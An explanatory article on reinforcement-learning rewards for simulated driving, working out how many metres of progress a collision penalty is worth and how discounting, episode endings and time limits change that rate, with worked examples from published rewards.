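# How many kilometres a crash is worth: the trade-off set by the weights in driving rewards

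## Driving rewards and the price they put on a crash

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule gives it points, and the training procedure adjusts it to score higher next time. Researchers use this method, mostly in simulators, to teach cars to keep a lane, cross an intersection or merge onto a highway. The scoring rule usually adds points for progress along the road and subtracts points for collisions.

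The reward for progress and the penalty for a collision together determine how much extra driving makes up for a crash, whether or not the designer worked it out. If a metre of progress earns 1 point and a collision loses 500, then 500 metres of extra driving offset one extra collision. A car that has learned the rule well should accept one whenever it gains more than 500 metres by doing so.

### One car on one route

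Suppose a driverless shuttle circles a fixed loop of town streets for a one-hour shift. The software that controls it is the agent, and everything the agent deals with, including the road surface and other traffic, is its environment. Ten times a second, the agent reads its sensors and picks a steering angle and an acceleration. The policy is the rule that determines what the agent does based on what it has sensed. A cautious policy brakes whenever somebody stands near the kerb, while a less cautious one keeps going. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the general scheme in these terms and defines the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

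At each time step, the agent receives a reward, which is a number of points set by a rule called the reward function. Suppose the rule gives 1 point per metre. At 40 km/h the shuttle covers about 1.1 metres in each time step of a tenth of a second, so it earns about 1.1 points per step. An episode is one complete drive, here the one-hour shift, and the return is the sum of its rewards. A shift of 40 km without a collision has a return of 40,000.

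Traffic varies from shift to shift, so the agent is trained to raise its average return over many shifts. A collision that happens once in 1,000 shifts lowers the average by a thousandth of its penalty. Training discourages collisions only to the extent that they lower this average. Most designers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which complicates the calculation, but the shuttle's return doesn't include one.

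### A reward with two terms

Give the shuttle 1 point per metre and take away C points per collision. Over a shift,

return = (1 × metres driven) − (C × collisions).

A weighted sum multiplies each measured item by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the driving rewards they reviewed add their terms together, some with hand-tuned weights. Driving rewards often use distance travelled or current speed as a proxy for progress.

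For simplicity, this comparison assumes that a collision deducts points but does not end the shift. A cautious policy covers 40 km per shift and has one collision in 1,000 shifts. A bold policy follows more closely and brakes later, covers 42 km per shift, and has five collisions in 1,000 shifts. Leaving the shuttle parked gives a return of zero and no collisions. The average return per shift depends on C as follows.

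| Penalty C (points per collision) | Cautious | Bold | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40,000 | 42,000 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 39,900 | 41,500 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 39,000 | 37,000 | 0 |
| 10,000,000 | 30,000 | −8,000 | 0 |
| 50,000,000 | −10,000 | −208,000 | 0 |

Over 1,000 shifts the bold policy gains 2,000 km and has four more collisions, which comes to 500 km, or 500,000 metres, per extra collision. It therefore has the higher return as long as C is below 500,000. In general, a policy with more collisions scores higher only if it gains more than C metres for each extra one. So C is an exchange rate, the number of metres of progress that offset one collision in the reward. The older term in decision analysis is "value trade-off", which Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines as the gain on one objective that compensates for a loss on another.

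The rate applies to single moments as well as whole shifts. Suppose a pedestrian is standing near the kerb, and slowing down would shorten the shuttle's distance by 10 metres by the end of the hour. Slowing down gives a higher expected reward if it reduces the chance of a collision by more than 10/C. With C at 1,000,000, the threshold is one in 100,000, so the shuttle should slow for a fairly remote danger. With C at 5, the threshold is 2, which no probability can reach, so the shuttle gets a higher expected reward by keeping its speed even if it is certain to hit the pedestrian.

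MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* lists the driving simulator's default rewards as 1 point per metre forward, minus 5 for a crash into a vehicle or an object, and a small bonus for speed. The crash penalty therefore cancels the reward for driving five metres, roughly the length of a car. A crash also ends the episode, so the agent loses the reward for the rest of the drive and a 10-point bonus for arriving. In most cases, the total loss is well above 5 points. In another set of MetaDrive environments, which use recorded trajectories, the default penalty is 1 point, whether the agent hits a person or a traffic cone. The developers invite users in the code to replace these defaults, but a researcher who keeps them also accepts the trade-off they set between distance and crashes.

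Another oddity of a flat penalty, as Abouelazm and colleagues point out, is that it penalises a low-speed bump as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Every collision is therefore worth the same number of kilometres.

If the shuttle had a single destination instead of a loop, hurrying would not earn it any extra metres, because the length of the trip would be fixed. Designers who want a prompt arrival often subtract a few points for each time step, reward speed, or give a one-time bonus at the destination. The crash penalty can then be expressed in hours or trips instead of metres. For example, if the reward subtracts 1 point per second and 3,600 points for a collision, a collision is equivalent to an hour of delay.

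### Why only the ratio of the weights matters

Suppose the designer doubles both weights, to 2 points per metre and 2C per collision. Every figure in the table doubles. The cautious policy's 39,000 becomes 78,000, the bold policy's 37,000 becomes 74,000, parking still scores zero, and the ranking stays as it was. Written with a weight for each term, the bold policy has the higher return when

(weight per metre × extra metres) > (weight per collision × extra collisions),

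which is the same as

extra metres per extra collision > weight per collision ÷ weight per metre.

Only the ratio of the two weights affects how the reward ranks policies. Weights of 1 and 500, of 2 and 1,000, and of 0.002 and 1 all produce the same ranking, and in each case a crash counts as much as 500 metres of driving. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls multiplying a reward by a positive constant "positive linear scaling". *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats it as obvious that such scaling leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

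Scale can matter to the learning algorithm even though it does not affect the ranking. Some algorithms add a separately weighted bonus for varied behaviour, so doubling the other two weights makes that bonus relatively smaller. The driving environments in highway-env's *Rewards* scale all rewards to between 0 and 1, partly because deep reinforcement learning tends to work better that way.

The other qualification is that adding a constant to every reward, unlike multiplying by a positive constant, can change the optimal policy when a collision can end the episode. The same developers write that adding a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged, which is true when every episode has the same length. But an agent that loses points at every step may do best by crashing early, which is why they forbid negative rewards.

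A collision penalty can't be judged by its size alone. Abouelazm and colleagues note that hand-set penalties are hard to interpret because so much depends on the size of the other terms. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) writes out published rewards in full, two of which subtract exactly 10 points for a collision. One, by Isele and colleagues, trains a car to cross intersections and gives 1 point for each successful crossing, minus a small penalty per time step, so a collision cancels out at least ten crossings. The other, by Chen and colleagues, rewards speed every tenth of a second, with up to 5 points each time at 5 metres per second. At that speed the car regains the 10 points in about a fifth of a second, over one metre of road.

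The same warning applies to comparisons between versions of one reward. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained two driving networks, one with a collision coefficient of 0.5 and one with 3.0. The second reward also has terms for comfort, speed and lane position that the first lacks, so the value of a stretch of driving changed along with the penalty, and the sixfold increase in the coefficient doesn't necessarily mean a sixfold increase in caution.

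Driving rewards usually include extra terms. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists bonuses for each collision-free time step, penalties for jerky steering, and terms for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. Each of these can change the reward for an ordinary metre of driving, and therefore how many metres make up for a crash.

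Ordinary talk about importance does not help much either. "Safety matters ten times as much as progress" has no definite meaning until somebody says how much safety and how much progress. Yet this is roughly how designers describe their choices. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) describes a system that steers cars through an intersection, with weights set by preliminary tuning over repeated training runs. It gives priority to collision avoidance, then to finishing the task, then to efficiency. This order of priorities is compatible with almost any exchange rate. Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight answers they got described some form of trial and error. Designers who work this way pick terms and weights, train, look at the driving and adjust, and the exchange rate is a by-product.

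Some current rewards are not plain sums. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. It multiplies progress by factors such as lane alignment and time to collision, so each metre adds less to the score when the car drives badly. Any stretch with a collision gets a flat minus 5. Progress still trades against collisions, but the rate varies with the quality of the driving, so it can't be calculated from a single pair of weights.

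### Whether to drive, and how boldly

The exchange rate answers two different questions, and it is easy to mix them up.

One decision is whether to drive at all, as people must decide in a snowstorm. The shuttle's alternative is to stay parked, which has a return of zero in the table. Driving scores higher than parking when the average distance per collision is more than C metres. This threshold is the break-even distance, which Knox and colleagues call the indifference point. The bold policy averages 8,400 km per collision, so it beats parking until C reaches 8.4 million. The cautious policy averages 40,000 km per collision and beats parking until C reaches 40 million.

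The other question is how much risk to take once the car is on the road. The answer depends on the extra distance per extra collision, not on the average. The bold policy averages 8,400 km per collision, but the last 2 km it drives per shift add one collision for every 500 km. At a penalty of 1,000,000, the bold policy is far better than parking but worse than the cautious one.

In the two-term reward, C determines both whether the car drives or stays parked and how it behaves in traffic, but it is compared with a different quantity in each case. A designer who checks only that the reward favours driving over parking has therefore learned little about the second. A penalty can also change one without directly changing the other. A reward by Wang and colleagues, also among those that Knox and colleagues wrote out, subtracts 50 points for a collision and 50 for running out of time, so a car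 that stays parked until time runs out loses as many points as one that crashes. The timeout penalty makes standing still a worse option, but it doesn't directly affect the choice between two policies that both arrive on time.

### Where the question came from

Much of the concern with everyday risk comes from *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016). Goodall, an engineer at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, thought the debate on the ethics of driverless cars had focused too much on the trolley problem, in which a vehicle must choose whom to kill. Most drivers never face that choice, but they do choose where to sit in the lane, how closely to follow, and how much room to leave a pedestrian, and each choice carries a small chance of a crash. When software makes these choices for many cars, small imbalances in risk lead to actual crashes. Goodall proposed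 multiplying the magnitude of each outcome by its probability, in common units, so that crash risk and travel time can be compared.

One of Goodall's examples comes from a 2015 Google patent. A driverless car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic light, and it could move into the left lane for a better view. The patent lists what might go wrong, with a magnitude and a probability for each item. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, and losing the camera's current view has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%. Both products equal 1, so the two items count equally in the decision. Goodall notes that the figures are only illustrative, but they set an exchange rate of 10,000 lost camera views to one struck pedestrian. Anyone can read this rate in the patent's table and object to it, which isn't possible with the rate inside most learned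 driving policies.

Knox and colleagues brought the question to reinforcement learning in a paper that first appeared in 2021 and was published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. They reviewed 19 publications on learned driving and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten described its reward, discount factor, time step and episode endings thoroughly, so they had to write to the researchers behind the other nine. Where they had enough information, they compared the returns of a parked car, a car that crashes halfway and a car that arrives, and looked for the number of kilometres per collision below which staying parked earns a higher return than driving.

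## Calculating the exchange rate from a reward function

The shuttle's exchange rate was easy to find because its reward had one term for distance and one for collisions. Published rewards are harder to convert because some give points for speed, some only for arriving, and some give no positive points. Two calculations cover most of them. The first gives the penalty-equivalent distance, which is the distance of ordinary driving whose reward offsets one collision penalty. The second gives the break-even distance.

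### Penalty-equivalent distance

Take an ordinary moment, with the car at its usual speed on a clear, straight road. Add up all the points it earns in one time step and divide by the metres it covers in that step. This gives the reward per metre, and then

penalty-equivalent distance = collision penalty ÷ reward per metre.

A reward in *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the car points at every time step equal to its forward speed in metres per second, minus a constant 0.1. A collision subtracts 200 points. Driving faster than 8 metres per second subtracts 10 points per step, so 8 is the natural cruising speed, at which the car earns 7.9 points per step. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, the car covers 0.8 metres per step and earns about 9.9 points per metre, so it makes up the 200 points in about 20 metres. If a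 step lasts 0.4 seconds, the car covers 3.2 metres per step and needs about 81 metres.

The second answer is four times the first, although every weight is the same. Rewarding speed at each step amounts to rewarding distance, because speed multiplied by the length of the step is the distance covered. Ignoring the small constant, the car earns 1 point divided by the step length in seconds for each metre, whatever its speed. Shorter steps therefore give more points per metre, but the collision penalty still applies only once, so a penalty-equivalent distance means little without the time step.

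The full version of this reward also subtracts 200 points at any step where the time to collision with a vehicle ahead falls below a safety threshold. With steps of a tenth of a second, a car that spends half a second below the threshold and then crashes loses a total of 1,200 points, equivalent to about 120 metres of driving. It is debatable whether the extra 1,000 points should count as part of the crash penalty, because a car that brakes just in time loses them too. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that with a collision penalty alone, a near miss scores the same as safe driving. Terms for nearby obstacles are meant to fix that, but they also make the exchange rate ambiguous, so it's best to give the figure with and without them.

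The calculation fails when a reward function assigns no value to driving an ordinary metre of road. Finding a rate then requires the returns of whole drives.

### Three drives

Knox and colleagues score their three drives on the same route: arriving has return G(success), crashing halfway after normal driving has return G(crash), and staying parked has return G(idle). Each return is the undiscounted sum of rewards.

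Now suppose the car sets out many times, arriving with probability p and crashing halfway otherwise. Driving and parking have the same average return when

G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Rearranging gives the number of arrivals per crash at that point:

p ÷ (1 − p) = (G(idle) − G(crash)) ÷ (G(success) − G(idle)).

The top of the fraction is the loss from crashing instead of staying put, and the bottom is the gain from arriving instead of staying put. If the loss is five times the gain, five arrivals make up for one crash. Each arrival covers the whole route, and the drive that ends in a crash covers half of it, so

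break-even distance = route length × [(G(idle) − G(crash)) ÷ (G(success) − G(idle)) + 0.5].

Knox and colleagues illustrate this with made-up returns of −10 for a crash, −5 for staying parked and 10 for arriving, on a route of 1 km. The equation becomes −5 = 10p − 10(1 − p), which gives p = 0.25, or one arrival for every three crashes. The break-even distance is (0.25 ÷ 0.75 + 0.5) × 1 km, or 0.83 km per collision. As a check, take four trips. One arrival covers 1 km and three crashes cover half a kilometre each, a total of 2.5 km for three collisions. The returns add up to 10 − 30 = −20, the same as leaving the car parked four times.

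For a reward like the shuttle's, the break-even distance equals the penalty-equivalent distance. With 1 point per metre, a penalty of C and a route of L metres, the three returns are L for arriving, L/2 − C for crashing and 0 for parking. The formula gives L × [(C − L/2) ÷ L + 0.5], which simplifies to C for any route length. The two distances differ when the parked car loses points or arrival earns a bonus, and most published rewards include at least one of these terms.

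### The axiom behind the equation, and when it has no solution

The comparison of the three drives uses a standard method for measuring how much somebody values something, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains with holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. They are offered a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until they are indifferent. If they are indifferent at a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's value is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The same preferences can be put on a scale from 0 to 1, with Bangkok at 0.75, or from 1 to 5, with Bangkok at 4. Likewise, adding the same number to all three driving returns doesn't change p.

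The assumption that such odds always exist is called the continuity axiom. Under this axiom, if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Stefánsson explains in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* that a person should therefore be willing to risk any outcome, however bad, for a high enough chance of a slight improvement. Many people are reluctant to accept this when the bad outcome is their own death. A common reply is that people cross the road to pick up a £5 note, and so accept a small chance of death for a trivial gain. Stefánsson agrees that people do this but adds that it doesn't make refusing the trade irrational.

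A reward function with a finite penalty, however large, can't express the view that no saving in travel time justifies any added risk of a death. As p rises from 0 to 1, the average return rises steadily from G(crash) to G(success). If G(idle) lies between them, the average return equals G(idle) at some value of p, and above that value the reward function favours taking the risk over staying idle.

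It's also hard to make an exception only for the worst crashes. Stefánsson considers a person who accepts gambles between neighbouring outcomes in a finely graded ranking, and who accepts that a slightly smaller chance of a bad outcome can offset its being slightly worse. By small steps down the ranking, say from a scratched bumper through a broken leg to a death, this person ends up accepting a gamble that includes the death. One way to avoid this is to set a threshold for catastrophe and stop making such trades there.

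The break-even equation has no valid solution when G(crash) is higher than G(idle). Suppose a reward gives 1 point per metre and subtracts 500 for a collision, and the route is 2 km long. A car that crashes halfway scores 1,000 minus 500, which is 500 points more than a parked car. Solving for p gives minus one third, which isn't a probability, because even a car that is certain to crash scores higher than one that stays parked. Knox and colleagues found the same problem in seven of the nine rewards they could score.

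In this example a crash still offsets 500 metres of driving, even though the equation has no solution. It has none because the worst policy it can describe, a crash on every trip, already covers 1,000 metres per collision. On an 800-metre route, the same reward would give the crashing car a total of −100 and a break-even distance of 500 metres. Whether the equation has a solution therefore depends partly on the length of the route, while the penalty-equivalent distance in a two-term reward does not.

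### Turning left across two lanes

Only two of the nine rewards have a break-even distance. One is the intersection reward in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017), which gives 1 point per crossing and deducts 10 for a collision. It also deducts 0.01 points for each 0.2-second step, and a trial ends after 20 seconds, or 100 steps.

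Knox and colleagues chose a left turn across two lanes. They assumed that the path is six lane widths long, at 3.35 metres each (about 0.02 km in total), and that a successful turn takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps.

| Drive | Time steps | Points for time | Other points | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 20 | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | 10 | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Stays parked | 100 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

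Under this reward, crashing is 9.1 points worse than staying parked, and arriving is 1.8 points better. The ratio is 5.06, so about five successful turns make up for one crash. The break-even success rate p is 9.1 ÷ 10.9, or 0.8349, so a car that crashes on nearly one turn in six scores the same on average as one that never moves. The break-even distance is (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 km = 0.11 km per collision.

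The parked car's lost point affects the result considerably. Measured against ordinary crossings at 0.8 points each, the 10-point penalty equals 12.5 turns, or 250 metres, more than twice the break-even distance. The assumed 4 seconds per turn matters much less. Using the average of 5.40 seconds that Isele and colleagues reported for successful turns by their best network raises the break-even distance only to 0.12 km.

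The trained car drove far more safely than the break-even distance would require. The best network collided once in 10,000 trials of this turn (0.01%). On a 20-metre path, that is one collision per 200 km or so, about 1,800 times the break-even distance. But the network mostly had to choose when to go rather than whether to go. Waiting one second loses 0.05 points, while crashing instead of arriving loses about 11. Without discounting, waiting a second raises the expected return if it lowers the chance of a collision by more than about one in 220, which is a much stricter standard than one crash in six turns.

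Isele and colleagues also ran trials in which objects hid part of the traffic, traffic was twice as dense, and the other cars never braked. A network that could only choose when to set off collided in 28% to 37% of these trials. The points for arriving, crashing and waiting were the same as in the other trials, so you can't work out a trained car's collision rate from its reward.

### Driving through a crowd

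The other reward with a solution comes from *LeTS-Drive* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2019), which steered a simulated car among pedestrians on maps 40 metres square. The program searches possible futures for the actions with the highest expected return, helped by neural networks trained to imitate another planner. The car loses 0.1 at each time step, another 0.1 whenever it accelerates or brakes, and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) if it collides at speed v. There are no positive rewards, so reaching the goal only stops the losses.

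No amount of driving can offset a penalty under this reward, so the reward has no penalty-equivalent distance. It does have a break-even distance, because a parked car keeps losing points until time runs out. Knox and colleagues assumed a 40-metre route and ten time steps per second. They took two averages from the published results, 29.6 seconds to reach the goal and 18.2 decelerations per drive. They also assumed the car hits somebody at its average speed of 40 ÷ 29.6, or 1.35 metres per second, about walking pace. The parked car stays parked for 120 seconds, the limit Cai and colleagues used when counting successes.

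| Drive | Points for time | Points for speed changes | Points for collision | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | −29.6 | −1.82 | 0 | −31.42 |
| Crashes halfway | −14.8 | −0.91 | −2,326.15 | −2,341.86 |
| Stays parked | −120 | 0 | 0 | −120 |

The collision penalty is 1,000 × (1.35² + 0.5), calculated with the unrounded speed. Crashing is 2,221.86 points worse than staying parked and arriving is 88.58 points better, a ratio of 25.08. This gives p = 0.9617 and a break-even distance of (25.08 + 0.5) × 0.04 km = 1.02 km per collision. The car loses 1 point per second, so the collision penalty equals about 39 minutes of delay.

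The preprint by Knox and colleagues gives a different crash return, −515.71, which is 15.71 points for half a drive plus 500 for the collision. This omits the speed-squared term, which would be right only if the car hit somebody at zero speed. The 2023 journal version has the same number, and both versions repeat it in the equation for p. With −515.71, that equation gives p = 0.817 and a break-even distance of 0.20 km. The published p of 0.9617 requires a crash return of about −2,342. Knox and colleagues evidently calculated with the right value and printed the wrong one, so their break-even distance of 1.02 km is unaffected.

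A smaller slip in the same line puts the 0.5 outside the bracket. Taken literally, this would make the collision penalty about 1,826 points and the break-even distance 0.80 km. The formula in the paper's list of rewards has the bracket in the right place and matches Cai and colleagues' formula.

LeTS-Drive collided in 0.2% of its drives. If each drive covered 40 metres, that is about one collision every 20 km, roughly twenty times the break-even distance. A simpler method in the same tests, which dodges pedestrians without planning ahead, collided in 17.1% of drives, so often that it would have scored higher under this reward by not moving.

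### Assumptions that need stating

A break-even distance depends on facts about the drive as well as on the weights. Each row of the following table changes one assumption in the LeTS-Drive calculation. The travel time stays at 29.6 seconds, so a longer route also means a faster car and a harder impact.

| Assumption | Break-even distance (km per collision) |
|---|---|
| As Knox and colleagues have it | 1.02 |
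| Route of 20 metres | 0.20 |
| Route of 60 metres | 3.1 |
| Impact at 3 metres per second | 4.3 |
| Speed in the penalty measured in km/h | 10.9 |
| Three time steps per second | 3.6 |
| As many accelerations as decelerations | 1.04 |

Knox and colleagues inferred the 40-metre route length from the size of the map. Cai and colleagues started the car from random positions, so the actual routes may have been shorter or longer. Where a paper gave too little information to estimate a route's length, Knox and colleagues assumed 1 km.

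Calculating the penalty-equivalent distance requires a normal cruising speed and, if the penalty grows with speed, an impact speed. The two may differ a lot, since a driver who sees the danger will brake before impact. Knox and colleagues generally assumed driving at least as good as the best reported results. In both worked examples, this assumption lowers the break-even distance, because a faster or smoother arrival makes driving more attractive relative to parking.

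Cai and colleagues call v the driving speed without giving a unit, and Knox and colleagues settled on metres per second after corresponding with them. In kilometres per hour, the same formula would make the collision penalty about ten times as large. Switching to kilometres per hour has the opposite effect when a reward gives points for speed, because it multiplies the reward for each metre by 3.6 and shrinks the penalty-equivalent distance accordingly.

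Knox and colleagues list time steps of a tenth of a second for LeTS-Drive, while Cai and colleagues ran its planner about three times a second. If the car lost its 0.1 points only at each new plan, it would lose fewer points per second, and the crash penalty would equal the points lost over a longer drive.

Knox and colleagues invited readers to try other assumptions and expected no qualitative change. The table partly supports this expectation, since even its longest break-even distance is only 11 km per crash. But that is more than fifty times the shortest, so quoting a break-even distance to two decimal places suggests far more precision than the method has.

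Abouelazm and colleagues consider the car's speed at impact a feasible measure of severity. The LeTS-Drive penalty rises with this speed, from 2,326 points at 1.35 metres per second to 9,500 points at 3 metres per second. LeTS-Drive's break-even distance of 1.02 km therefore applies only to collisions at walking pace.

Other rewards vary the penalty with what the car hits. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) deducts 10 points for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for leaving the road. Arriving earns 25. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian is one and a half times that for hitting a vehicle, but either collision also ends the drive, so the car misses the 25 points for arriving. Before counting any lost progress, hitting a pedestrian is therefore 40 points worse than a successful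 trip and hitting a vehicle is 35 points worse, a difference of about 14%.

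## How discounting, time limits and episode endings change the rate

In the last of these rewards, most of the loss from hitting a pedestrian comes from the rule that ends the drive at a collision, not from the penalty. Such rules, together with the discount factor, the time limit and the length of a time step, can change the exchange rate more than tenfold even when the weights stay the same.

### When a crash ends the drive

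If a collision ends the episode, the car loses the penalty and also whatever it would have earned by driving on:

price of a crash = collision penalty + future reward lost.

Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second and earns 1 point per metre. With time steps of a tenth of a second, it earns 1 point per step. A discount factor of 0.99 multiplies each reward by 0.99 for every step it lies in the future, so on a long road the car's future rewards add up to 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100 points. A crash that ends the drive therefore loses about 100 metres of driving on top of the penalty. The total loss is 105 points for a penalty of 5 and 600 points for a penalty of 500, so termination matters most when the penalty is small.

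Some designers rely mainly on termination to discourage crashes. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated car up to 100 points for the percentage of its route completed, and ended the drive at any collision with a penalty of 1 point. Their training routes were 1 km long, so the penalty equals 10 metres of progress. In tests the trained car averaged 16.4 km/h, or about 0.46 metres per step. At that speed, with their discount factor of 0.99, ending the drive forfeits future reward worth about 46 metres. A collision therefore loses the car the equivalent of about 56 metres, more than four fifths of it from termination.

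Dropping the collision penalty can make a crash lower a car's score by more, if the car is also removed when it crashes. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) gave each simulated car 1 point for reaching its goal and subtracted 0.75 for a collision, after which the car could drive on. Without discounting, a car that crashes once and then arrives scores 0.25, which is 0.75 less than a clean trip but more than a parked car gets. Their simulator can also remove a car when it collides, so that it can no longer earn the goal point. With the same penalty, a crash would then be 1.75 points worse than a clean trip. With removal and no penalty, an option they also discuss, it would be 1 point worse, still more than the 0.75 lost when the car can drive on.

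If a crash brings no penalty and doesn't end the episode, the car loses only the speed that the impact takes off. *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained a car this way in a racing game. The car hit things less often as training went on, because hits slowed it down, but after training it still hit 5.44 objects per kilometre.

The rate depends on how the learning algorithm treats a collision, not on whether the simulator restarts. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a robot carry on in the same scene after a collision but marked every collision as terminal in the training data, so nothing the robot earned afterwards could offset the penalty. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, multiplying all later reward by a factor between 0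 and 1 that shrinks as the violation gets worse. In the example of the car at 10 metres per second, a factor of 0.5 would make a violation equivalent to about 50 metres of driving.

In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) removed the explicit collision penalty in a test they call "no-reward-after-collision", and their car still had few collisions. But their reward also included a vision-language model's judgements of risk, so the result doesn't show that lost future reward is enough by itself to keep collisions low.

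### The price near the end of a drive

A car close to its destination has little future reward to lose in a crash. Ten metres from the end of the route, a crash under Jaeger and colleagues' reward loses 1 point as a penalty and about 1 point of progress, equivalent to 20 metres instead of 56. In *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the collision penalty is smallest at the beginning of the drive, because it is 20 points or half of what the car has earned so far, whichever is less. If the car has earned 1 point per metre and nothing else, a collision after 10 metres loses it 5 points, and the full penalty applies only from 40 metres on.

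A time limit can have the same effect as a nearby destination, depending on how the algorithm handles it. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes termination from truncation. After termination, the agent earns no more reward. Truncation means that the time limit has stopped the run, and the algorithm adds an estimate of the reward the agent would have earned afterwards. One second before the limit, the car at 10 metres per second would lose 10 metres of further travel by crashing if the limit counts as termination, and about 100 if it counts as truncation. With a 5-point penalty, a crash loses 15 points in the first case and about 105 in the second.

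*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) includes a small driving problem built around this effect. A car is in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. At each step it can stay in the queue or overtake. Staying gives it a 50% chance of moving up one place, while overtaking gives it an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. Reaching the exit earns 1 point, and a collision has no penalty.

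When a car is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking gets it out 80% of the time and waiting only 50%. With two steps left, waiting first and overtaking only if necessary succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. Overtaking straight away succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, assuming that it leaves the car where it was 10% of the time, so the extra step makes waiting, the safe choice, the better first move. Agents that received the remaining time as an input learned to adjust their risk in this way, while agents without it settled on a fixed mix of safe and dangerous moves.

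That behaviour is right if the car really has a deadline. If the time limit exists only to keep training runs short, the car learns to take risks for no reason.

### A gain now against a crash later

Discounting also shrinks the penalty for a future crash. With steps of a tenth of a second and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for a crash ten seconds away is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰, which leaves about 37% of it. With a factor of 0.9, a crash three seconds away keeps about 4% of its penalty.

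Discounting favours manoeuvres that gain something now and raise the risk later, such as closing up on the car in front. Suppose closing up immediately gains 10 metres, at 1 point per metre, and a crash loses 1,000 points. Without discounting, closing up raises the expected return only if it adds less than a 1% chance of a crash. With a discount factor of 0.99 applied every tenth of a second, that threshold rises to 2.7% if the crash would come ten seconds later. With a factor of 0.9 and a crash three seconds later, it rises to 24%.

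Discounting shrinks the gain and the crash penalty by the same factor when they are equally far off, and it shrinks the gain more when the crash would come first. In Isele and colleagues' left turn, the car earns one point for arriving, about 20 steps after it sets off. That point is worth 0.82 at the start, while the penalty for a collision in the first step counts almost in full.

The queue problem behaves similarly without a time limit. One place from the exit, waiting is better than overtaking at a discount factor of 0.99, but overtaking is better below about 0.86, because the delay from waiting then reduces the value of the point for arriving by more than the collision risk does.

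*Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) treats a discount factor as a set of probabilities for how long the episode will last, so a factor of 0.99 is like a 1% chance at every step that the drive stops. With ten steps a second, the car plans as if it had about ten seconds left on average, however long the route is.

How many seconds ahead a discount factor reaches depends on the time step, so the factor is hard to interpret alone. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, eight used, or probably used, a factor of 0.99, but their steps differed in length. In the racing game, a step lasts a thirtieth of a second, so a crash ten seconds ahead counts for 5% of its penalty. A crash that far ahead counts for 61% with Isele and colleagues' steps of 0.2 seconds, and 78% with Chen and colleagues' decisions every 0.4 seconds.

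Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of their calculations. They treat the undiscounted return as the correct objective for drives that end, and the discount factor as an aid to the learning algorithm. There is a good case for this, because a crash at the end of a trip harms people as much as one at the start. Leaving out discounting also means that a weak penalty can't be justified by the crash being a few seconds away.

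But discounting sometimes replaces a weight that the designer would otherwise have to set. Jaeger and colleagues did not include a preference for quick arrival in their reward because discounting already supplies one. Without discounting, a five-minute trip and a ten-minute trip on their route would score the same, and a crash halfway along it would lose 51 of the 100 points. That loss is equivalent to 510 metres, about nine times the discounted figure. The discounted rate is the better guide to what the trained car will do, although the undiscounted rate is more useful for checking what the designer has written down.

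### What a parked car scores

The time limit also affects the break-even distance for Isele and colleagues' reward and for LeTS-Drive, because it determines how many points a parked car loses. In the following table, only the parked car's score varies.

| Reward | Treatment of the parked car | Parked score | Break-even distance (km per collision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isele and colleagues | Never starts the episode | 0 | 0.26 |
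| | 20-second limit | −1 | 0.11 |
| | 60-second limit | −3 | 0.05 |
| LeTS-Drive | Never starts the episode | 0 | None |
| | 60-second limit | −60 | 3.2 |
| | 120-second limit | −120 | 1.02 |
| | 600-second limit | −600 | 0.14 |

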